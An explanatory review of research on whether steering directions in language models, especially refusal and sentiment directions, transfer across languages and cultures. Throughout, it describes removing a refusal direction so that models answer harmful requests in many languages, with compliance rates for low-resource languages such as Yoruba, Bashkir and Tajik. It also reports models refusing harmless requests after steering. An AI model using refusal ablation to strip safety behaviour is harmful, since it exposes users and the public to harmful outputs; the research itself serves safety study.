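# Do value-laden steering directions transfer across languages and cultures?

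## What a steering direction is and what it means for one to transfer

A steering direction is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that researchers add to or remove from a large language model's internal activity to change what the model writes. One vector can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, and another can make it continue a positive film review in a negative tone. The method does not change the model's weights and often needs only a few dozen example texts of each kind. Researchers use it both to study what models represent and to control what they do.

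Some of these directions are value-laden. They correspond to refusing a harmful request, to good or bad feeling, or to moral approval. Researchers have computed most of them from English text, but the models work in dozens of languages. Experiments can answer the engineering question of whether an English direction also works in Korean or Yoruba, but the same experiments may not show whether it separates good from bad where speakers of those languages would.

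### From sentences to a vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, that vector is 2,304 numbers long and passes through 26 layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector (Billa, 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*). This running total is called the residual stream. Course notes by the Bau Lab, a group that studies the internals of neural networks, trace the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Steering relies on the fact that a change to the stream partway through the layers reaches every later layer.

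To find a direction, researchers begin with a contrast set: two groups of texts that differ in one property. Take positive and negative sentences. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled a film-review template either with words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or with words such as "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and subtracted the average for the negative reviews from the average for the positive ones. With A for the positive group and B for the negative group, the result is

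v = mean(A) − mean(B)

and its name is the difference in means. Whatever the two groups have in common drops out of the subtraction: the grammar of the template, the topic of films, the fact that the sentences are in English. Whatever systematically separates the groups stays in, wanted or unwanted. If the positive reviews happened to be longer, v would partly encode length.

There are two ways to use the vector. Addition changes the stream x at some layer to

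x′ = x + a·v

where the number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the text towards the negative group. Tigges and colleagues started a model on an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction; the continuations became steadily more negative and mostly stayed coherent. Removal, which the literature also calls ablation, first scales v to length 1, giving the unit vector u, and then subtracts the projection of x on u:

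x′ = x − (x·u)u

The product x·u measures how far x extends along u. Subtracting (x·u)u from x reduces that extent to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the same method to find the best-known value-laden direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they contrasted harmful with harmless requests in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that made the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added. The method yields a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, so they tested the candidates on further prompts and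 kept the one that worked best. Adding it at a single layer was enough to produce refusals, but suppressing refusals required removing it at every layer.

Later work found that refusal has more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging and found several refusal directions that act independently, as well as cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. The number of dimensions also depends on the kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension was enough to switch safety refusals on and off in two small models, but five did not reliably control refusals outside safety, such as those of a model told to decline everything.

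### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the same model read positive and negative sentences in English and in another language, B.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of positive sentences | (3, 1) | (1.8, 4.5) |
| Mean of negative sentences | (1, 1) | (1, 3.9) |
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Length of the difference | 2 | 1 |

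The sentences in B lie around 4 on the vertical axis, while the English ones lie at 1. This offset comes from the language, not the sentiment, and both groups share it, so it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The resulting vectors for the two languages point roughly the same way. Cosine similarity measures how closely they align. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Here that gives (2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) / (2 × 1) = 0.8, on a scale where 1 means parallel, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

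A cosine of 0.8 is unremarkable in two dimensions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors almost always have a cosine near zero. Tigges and colleagues obtained sentiment directions by five different methods. These directions had cosines of between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. By that standard, the directions for the two languages in the example agree closely.

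They still do not agree closely enough for the English vector to work in B as it does in English. Adding the full vector, (2, 0), to a sentence in B moves it 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 along B's own sentiment axis. The average negative and positive sentences in B are only 1 apart, so the push overshoots by 60 per cent. It also moves the sentence 1.2 at right angles to B's axis, which changes something else. That might be the formality of the text, its topic, or even the language in which the model replies. Reducing the strength to 0.625 makes the movement along B's axis exactly 1, but there is still 0.75 of sideways movement for every 1 of intended movement, because that ratio depends on the angle, not on the strength.

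Removing the English direction closes the gap between good and bad in English but not in B. It sets the horizontal coordinate to zero, so both English means move to (0, 1). The means in B become (0, 4.5) and (0, 3.9), which are still 0.6 apart, more than half of their original distance.

Reading is easier than steering here, but B needs a different threshold from English. A threshold for sorting English sentences can be set at a horizontal value of 2, halfway between the English means. Both means in B, 1.8 and 1, fall below 2, so the English threshold would label nearly everything in B negative. With a threshold of 1.4, the same direction separates the two groups, provided that the sentences within each group do not scatter too widely. When an English direction is reported to "fail" in another language, the problem may therefore be the direction, its length or only the threshold.

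### Three things that transfer can mean

Decoding transfer holds when a direction from one language separates the same two classes of text in another. Steering transfer holds when adding or removing the direction changes the model's behaviour in the other language. Equivalence of meaning is a stricter condition that requires the direction to represent what speakers of the other language would themselves call good, bad, harmful or wrong.

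Tigges and colleagues found an early sign of decoding transfer. They derived a sentiment direction from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, then coloured each token in the French opening of *Harry Potter* by its projection onto that direction. The most extreme values matched the sentiment of the French words. They presented this as an illustration on one passage, and it does not show whether the direction would change French text that a model was writing.

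Even within English, the best direction for reading a concept is not always the best for changing the model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions that runs from the difference in means to a direction that also corrects for the spread within each group. The corrected direction works better for reading because it gives less weight to dimensions in which sentences of the same class vary a great deal. Given one text of each class, it ranked the pair correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference in means across the two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, however, the best reading direction shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did with the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two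 were about equally good at steering, so how much they differ in steering depends on the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another. Reading directions kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and did worse than the reading directions in 11 of 12 pairs. Two languages inside one model are more alike than two models, because the same weights process both. Still, showing that an English direction can classify Thai sentences does not show that it can steer the model in Thai, since reading tends to transfer better than steering.

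Steering sometimes fails even when the model's residual stream clearly contains the relevant information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a feature of a model's failures on medical questions that a simple classifier could read from the stream with over 80 per cent accuracy. A moderate push along the classifier's direction moved the model's exam score from 65.1 to 66.7 per cent, which chance could explain, and a push twice as strong cut it to 61.4. Billa offers an explanation for such failures. In Gemma-2-2B, a small auxiliary network could recover most answers to simple factual and arithmetic prompts from layer 15, yet adding a difference in means at the middle of the model had no effect. Steering worked only in the late layers, once the direction lined up with the step that turns the stream into words. A direction might therefore line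 up with the English words for a concept but miss the Thai ones.

Successful steering also doesn't establish what a direction represents. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing hate speech, declining to help with crimes, turning down requests that presuppose a human body, and asking for missing details. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly unrelated. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, with nearly the same trade-off between the two, though the manner of refusal differed. A researcher who only counted refusals could therefore conclude that a direction for "this question is incomplete" represented danger.

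A low cosine similarity between an English and a Korean steering vector is weak evidence that the two would have different effects. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, compared refusal vectors from three training methods. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted through largely the same internal connections, with an overlap of about 90 per cent or more.

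Refusing a request is also distinct from judging it harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports in its review of earlier work that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse, and that a trick prompt can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If an English refusal direction switches refusals off in Thai, the model evidently declines requests in both languages through some common mechanism. The experiment would not measure whether the model sorts requests into harmful and harmless as Thai speakers would.

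### Why a translated test leaves culture out

The usual way to test a direction in another language is to translate the English test. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages for their refusal experiments. This is a sensible way to find out whether languages share a mechanism, because the content stays fixed while the language varies. But the labels also stay fixed, so a request labelled harmful in English keeps that label in Thai, and the test leaves out requests that only Thai speakers would object to. For example, Thai law punishes insults to the king with prison, but a list of harmful requests compiled in English is unlikely to include a request for such an insult.

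Fluency does not close this gap. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 factual questions that were sourced natively in 11 language groups rather than translated. It found that strong performance across languages could hide large losses on local cultural knowledge. Values are distinct from factual knowledge but show a similar pattern. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared the answers of Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. As the models became more capable, their answers in Portuguese moved closer to those of the people surveyed, but the pattern in other languages was inconsistent.

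Writing the test afresh in each language would help, but people who share a language may not share a culture. Spanish speakers in Lima and Madrid, for example, live with different histories and penal codes. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. The paper surveys 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and, for three of the languages, works out where the people who wrote the posts lived. Most of the English posts came from the United States and the United Kingdom, most of the Arabic ones from Jordan, and most of the Spanish ones from Chile and Spain. A contrast set drawn from those Spanish datasets would therefore contain little from Lima.

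*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the country matters when the language stays the same. People in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged the same 1,580 English posts, with five people per country judging each post, and the majority view was taken as each country's judgement. All five countries agreed on 56.2 per cent of the posts. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7 per cent, and Singapore and South Africa on 74 per cent. Because people within one country also disagree, Lee and colleagues formed random groups of annotators, regardless of nationality, for comparison. Pairs of countries agreed markedly less often than pairs of random groups.

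Random disagreement between annotators would shorten a steering vector without changing its direction. If the two groups of a contrast set are equally large and a share q of the labels flips at random, each group becomes a mixture of the original two, and the difference in means shrinks from v to (1 − 2q)·v. With the 26 per cent disagreement between Singapore and South Africa, the vector would keep 48 per cent of its length. Disagreement that follows a pattern can also change the direction. If annotators in one country read a certain kind of sarcasm as hateful and those in another do not, the posts that change groups resemble one another, and the vector turns. The comparison with random groups suggests that the disagreement is patterned. Two countries could then yield different English directions for hatefulness, and calling either one "the English direction" would hide whose judgements went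 into it.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages also differ in how much a model has had to learn from. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines high-resource languages by their wealth of text collections, dictionaries, grammars and software tools, and names English, Spanish, French, Chinese and German. Low-resource languages have few of these. A common scale, due to Joshi and colleagues, looks at how much raw text a language has and how much of it people have labelled for training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) condenses that scale into three levels:

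| Level | Share of the world's languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | about 1.5% | 4.7 billion | English, Mandarin, Arabic, Hindi, Italian |
| Mid | about 4.5% | 1.8 billion | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew |
| Low | about 94% | 1.2 billion | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani |

The labels are less precise than the table suggests. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what it covers, since a language can lack text, tools or several things at once. A low level also doesn't imply few speakers. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of language technology in Nigeria, treats the country's three major languages as low-resource, though Hausa and Yoruba each have tens of millions of speakers. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because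 the shortage can change and isn't a property of the language itself.

When a steering direction fails to transfer to a low-resource language, the cause may be a lack of training data rather than a difference in values. If an English direction for harmfulness has no effect in Guarani, people in Paraguay may judge harm differently, or the model may have seen too little Guarani to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

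## How multilingual models share concepts between languages

An English steering direction can work in Korean only if the model uses some of the same internal vectors for both languages. Experiments since 2024 have found that models share a good deal between languages, mostly in their middle layers. Training a model to predict the next token does not guarantee this overlap. The model could learn unrelated vectors for English and Korean, and adding an English direction while it processes Korean text would then amount to adding noise.

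### From words to concepts and back

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential study of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on text that was about 90 per cent English. The researchers gave these models prompts with a single correct next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. They then applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it were the final layer. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word became more likely than "flower" only towards the end. Wendler and colleagues proposed that early layers process the input, middle layers work on concepts, and late layers turn the result into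 words of the output language.

The logit lens only reads the residual stream, so it cannot show whether the model relies on what the lens picks up. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* using pairs of translation runs in Llama-2. In one pair, the first run translates "book" from German into Italian and the second translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's residual stream from the first run into the second, at one layer at a time, and checked which word the second run produced.

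| Layer of the copy | Output of the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copy changed nothing. In the next few layers, it transferred the answer's language but not its concept, and in later layers it transferred both. In this task, the model determines the output language before the concept, and a researcher can change one without changing the other.

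Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports similar evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers broke the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, and traced how features activate one another. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and opposites activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well, though the replacement had to be about six times as strong as in an ordinary prompt. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so transfer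 may improve with scale.

To measure where the sharing happens, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly it responded to the five languages. If p is the share of a feature's active texts that belong to one language, the score is

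H = −Σ p·log p

summed over the languages and divided by its maximum, log 5. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds equally to French and German and to nothing else scores 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

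### Neutral ground or English ground

Researchers disagree about whether the shared space favours any language. On the neutral account, the vector for a word is the sum of a part c for the concept and a part l for the language. Averaging the vectors for one word over k languages then gives

c + (l₁ + … + lₖ)/k

and the concept survives intact while the language parts blur. If concept and language were entangled, the average would be a muddle that the model could not translate. Dumas and colleagues averaged a word's vector over five input languages and inserted it into a French-to-Chinese translation. The model became more likely to produce the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. They found the same in models from several other developers.

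These experiments used simple words. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods. Many moral and emotional words may also be more closely tied to one language than a word like "lemon" is.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences and concluded that the concepts models share between languages are represented in a space closest to English. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Google's Gemma-2-27B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.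 Schut and colleagues also computed steering vectors for topics such as animals in five languages. The English vectors were generally better at bringing the topic into a sentence than vectors from any other language, including the sentence's own. They argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space is neutral between languages.

That inference may not hold, because the models had seen far more English than Dutch, and the English vector may just be a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The averaging experiment is consistent with this, since averaging reduces noise. English vectors also don't always work better. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad", and the English pair worked about as well as the Spanish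 or Chinese one.

When a model's internal representations favor one language, which language it is seems to depend on the training data. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, represented English text in its intermediate layers with vectors closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language, favored none, yet its vectors for a sentence and its translation were still more alike than those for unrelated sentences. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and the middle layers still became the most multilingual. A shared space therefore does not require English, but a model trained mostly on English can find English words the easiest to produce from that space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English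 words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages.

Shared concepts in a model's middle layers are also not enough for steering to work, because the model has to convert text into those concepts and back again. Harrasse and colleagues examined cases that their models got right in English but wrong in other languages. They traced the failures partly to weak features in the late layers, which turn concepts into words, and partly to weaker groups of shared features in the middle layers. In Arabic, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also often cut words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble. An English steering direction might therefore reach the right concept in Arabic but have little effect on the text.

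A shared space also doesn't guarantee the same answer in every language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models factual questions in six languages. Some questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. The mix of answers shifted with the language of the question, much more for people's occupations than for capital cities. Manev then built vectors in Gemma 3 12B by contrasting answers typical of English with those typical of German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Adding these vectors to English prompts moved the answers towards the other language in eight of nine settings. However, the best layer and strength varied, and instructing the model to answer from the perspective of a speaker of the other language worked better overall. Similarly, a model might have one shared direction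 for "wrong" but place different acts along it depending on the language of the prompt.

### A baseline from directions without values

Cultures probably disagree less about metaphor, logic and the choice of output language than about harm or virtue, so steering directions for these features help show how far a direction can transfer through the shared representation space alone. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for up to 500 figurative examples and for the same number of plain image captions. They added the direction while a model continued a plain caption in a different language, and another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

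Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, the rate rose from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. The rise was statistically significant in 233 combinations, the rate fell significantly in 6, and the change was not significant in the other 169. On average, the rate rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

Steering directions from one language can work well in other languages even when that language is itself hard to steer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but directions from other languages lowered the Bengali rate by 0.6. German showed the opposite pattern, with an average gain of 19.4 points when steered with other languages' directions, while its own directions raised the rate elsewhere by only 6.7. The average for Bengali directions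 is high partly because it excludes Bengali, the hardest language to steer. Even so, the model evidently represented figurative language in Bengali but had trouble writing it. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral. Ministral also responded better to steering in Bengali, with gains of 4.4 to 8.7 points depending on the source language.

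Liu and colleagues then separated what languages share from what is specific to each. For each target language, they averaged the directions from the other languages, then removed the part along this average from the target's own direction. The average matched or beat the target's own direction in 15 of 24 model-language pairs, and the remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24. Some of what transfers may not be figurativeness, though, because the examples and the captions also differ in genre and register, and averages of directions for the *other* figures of speech also raised the rate.

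The effect of steering on reasoning also depends on the model. Language models often accept a syllogism because its conclusion sounds plausible, whether or not it follows from the premises. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction built from English syllogisms in nine other languages, from German to Telugu. In the simplest version, a classifier trained on English predicts from the model's activity whether the argument is valid. The method then moves the activity towards the average for valid or invalid arguments, depending on the prediction. Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows.

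| Model | English, before | English, after | Nine other languages, before | Nine other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 89.6 | 67.4 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 92.5 | 60.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 77.0 |

In Qwen and Gemma, accuracy in the other languages rose nearly as much as in English. In Mistral it rose by 11.5 points, compared with 28.5 in English, which Maraia and colleagues attribute to the classifier. When the classifier judged a Mistral example correctly, steering almost always led to the right answer, in every language. Reading therefore transferred worse than steering here, whereas Sadeghi and Becker found the reverse between models. But this is an easy test of steering, because the steering already contains the classifier's answer and the model only has to repeat it. Two more elaborate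 versions replaced the averages with neural networks, and their results outside English varied by model. They did as well as the simple version in Qwen and brought smaller gains in Gemma. In Llama, both left accuracy slightly or clearly below its unsteered level, and in Mistral one of them did, at 55.7 per cent.

The language of a text can also supply a direction, like the offset in the two-dimensional example that put Language B around 4 on the vertical axis and English at 1. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed such offsets as the average difference between parallel texts in English and another language, for 19 languages in all. They used them on prompts that contain worked examples in English followed by a question in the other language, most simply by adding the offset to the examples. On a mathematics test in 12 languages, this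 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.0 to 65.9 per cent. Using the offset of the language with the most similar offset gave 63.6, the least similar gave 62.1, and a random vector of the same length gave 62.4. The offsets cluster by language family, but on this test the most similar language's offset gave an accuracy only about one point higher than a random vector did.

Tools built on English text can also weaken transfer. Researchers often take steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained only on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on many languages, using both to switch a model's output language. The multilingual autoencoders gave more reliable control and better text in Gemma-2-9B,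 with smaller gains in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also proposes steering at the layer where half of the variation among the language vectors lies along one common direction, so that the languages have enough in common for fluent text but differ enough for a vector to single one out.

### What to expect of value-laden directions

If value-laden directions behave like these, an English direction for refusal or for good feeling should usually have the intended effect in other languages, though the size of the effect will depend on the source language, the target language and the model. Significant reversals should be rare, but many cases should show no clear effect. English may not be the best source language, and averaging directions from several languages may work better than using any one of them. Refusal seems likely to transfer well because its directions are nearly parallel across languages.

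The baseline also helps show whether a transfer failure comes from a shortage of training data or a difference in values. If a moral direction and a metaphor direction both fail in Bengali in the same model, the model's weak Bengali is enough to explain the moral direction's failure. If a metaphor direction transfers well between two languages but a moral approval direction does not, a plausible explanation is that writers in the two languages call different things good or wrong.

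## Refusal directions tested in other languages

The evidence that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' experiments in 14 languages. In 13 of these, chat models refuse most harmful requests. Other researchers have since applied the method to languages in which models refuse few harmful requests, such as Bashkir and Tajik. A direction computed from English prompts still controls many refusals in these languages, but one computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts often fails, even in the language it came from.

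### How often models refuse without steering

PolyRefuse, the translated collection by Wang and colleagues, contains the same 572 harmful test requests in each of 14 languages, which span seven writing systems. To check the translations, they translated the requests back into English and scored how closely the meaning matched the original. Dutch scored 91 out of 100, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) obtained 92 for Yoruba with a similar check in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, so the lower score may partly reflect the tools Wang and colleagues used.

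To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues translated each reply into English and used WildGuard, an open classifier, to label it as a refusal or an answer. The compliance rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
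| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is a clear outlier. Llama's rates for Japanese and Korean are also more than ten times its English rate, although both languages have plenty of digital text.

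Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a model stably and robustly refuses harmful requests in it. They highlight compliance rates above 10 per cent as a warning sign, but still count Thai in Qwen (21.0 per cent) and Korean in Llama (29.2 per cent) as safety-aligned. In practice, the label covers every language in the table except Yoruba.

The rates also depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Llama refused only 50.5 per cent of the harmful Korean requests, which implies a compliance rate much higher than 29.2 per cent. In most languages, the models rarely refused harmless requests. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 43.5 per cent of harmful requests and 39.8 per cent of harmless ones, so most of its Yoruba refusals seem to have little to do with harm.

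### Removing and adding a direction

Removing the English refusal direction while a model replies in another language tests causally whether the two languages share a refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues did this with models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2), and compliance rose substantially in all 14 languages. They describe the transfer from English as near-perfect.

They then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each one from three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90 per cent in all the safety-aligned languages, whichever language the direction came from. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred widely. English therefore had no special role in this test, although English vectors were generally the best at steering topics in Schut and colleagues' experiments.

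Removing a vector could also raise compliance by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues checked for this in English with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 99 to 2 per cent, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. They also tried removing two other difference-in-means vectors that their selection procedure had rejected. The refusal rate was 100 per cent after removing one and 55 per cent after removing the other, and both removals lowered the MMLU score by more than two points. So removing the refusal direction has a specific effect, but removing an unsuitable vector can also suppress many refusals.

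Compliance does not always mean the model produced something harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma stopped refusing but wrote a positive message instead of the abusive one requested. Wang and colleagues report that such replies are a fairly small share of the total.

Removing the English refusal direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 per cent, so Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depended largely on a direction shared with English. But directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. They worked better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

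In the reverse test, adding the English, German or Thai direction lowered compliance to near zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without safety alignment. This fits the addition result better than the removal result, since removal had a large effect on Gemma in Yoruba.

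A test of an added refusal direction needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones alone. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, counted refusals of both. In Mistral-7B, the English direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in Igala, a language of north-central Nigeria, by 75 percentage points, and the model refused only 6 per cent of harmless ones. In Llama-3-8B, the rate rose by 81 points, but the model then refused every harmless request too. Faruna also read a sample of 128 replies and found that most of the apparent refusals in the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language.

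In Arabic, Faruna found the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had reported. Adding the English direction lowered refusal rates by 10 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 in Llama-3.1-70B. This result needs replication because Faruna's Arabic figures are inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B, they include a 21-point increase from a refusal rate of 90 per cent, which would put the final rate above 100 per cent.

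### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its behaviour was typical of such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check machine translations of the requests, and was least confident about the Bashkir. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B. Without steering, the model complied with 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik.

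A high starting rate makes raw results hard to compare. Compliance in Tajik cannot rise by more than 8 points, while in English it can rise by 95. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalised effect:

effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This is the share of the possible increase that actually took place. An effect of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that it refused more than before. Removing the Belarusian direction, for example, left compliance in Bashkir at 89.5 per cent, which gives

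(0.895 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.016 / 0.121 = 0.13

The model initially refused about 69 of the 572 test requests in Bashkir, and it answered 9 more after the intervention. This small rise could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the new share of requests answered (86.9 to 92.1 per cent) includes the original share.

The same calculation for all 16 combinations gives the following effects.

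| Direction computed from | On English | On Belarusian | On Bashkir | On Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works well in every language tested, including the two where the model rarely refuses. Wang and colleagues' result for Gemma in Yoruba is consistent with this: compliance rises from 57 to 87 per cent, an effect of (0.87 − 0.57) / 0.43 = 0.70. When the models do refuse in these languages, the refusal seems to depend largely on something shared with English.

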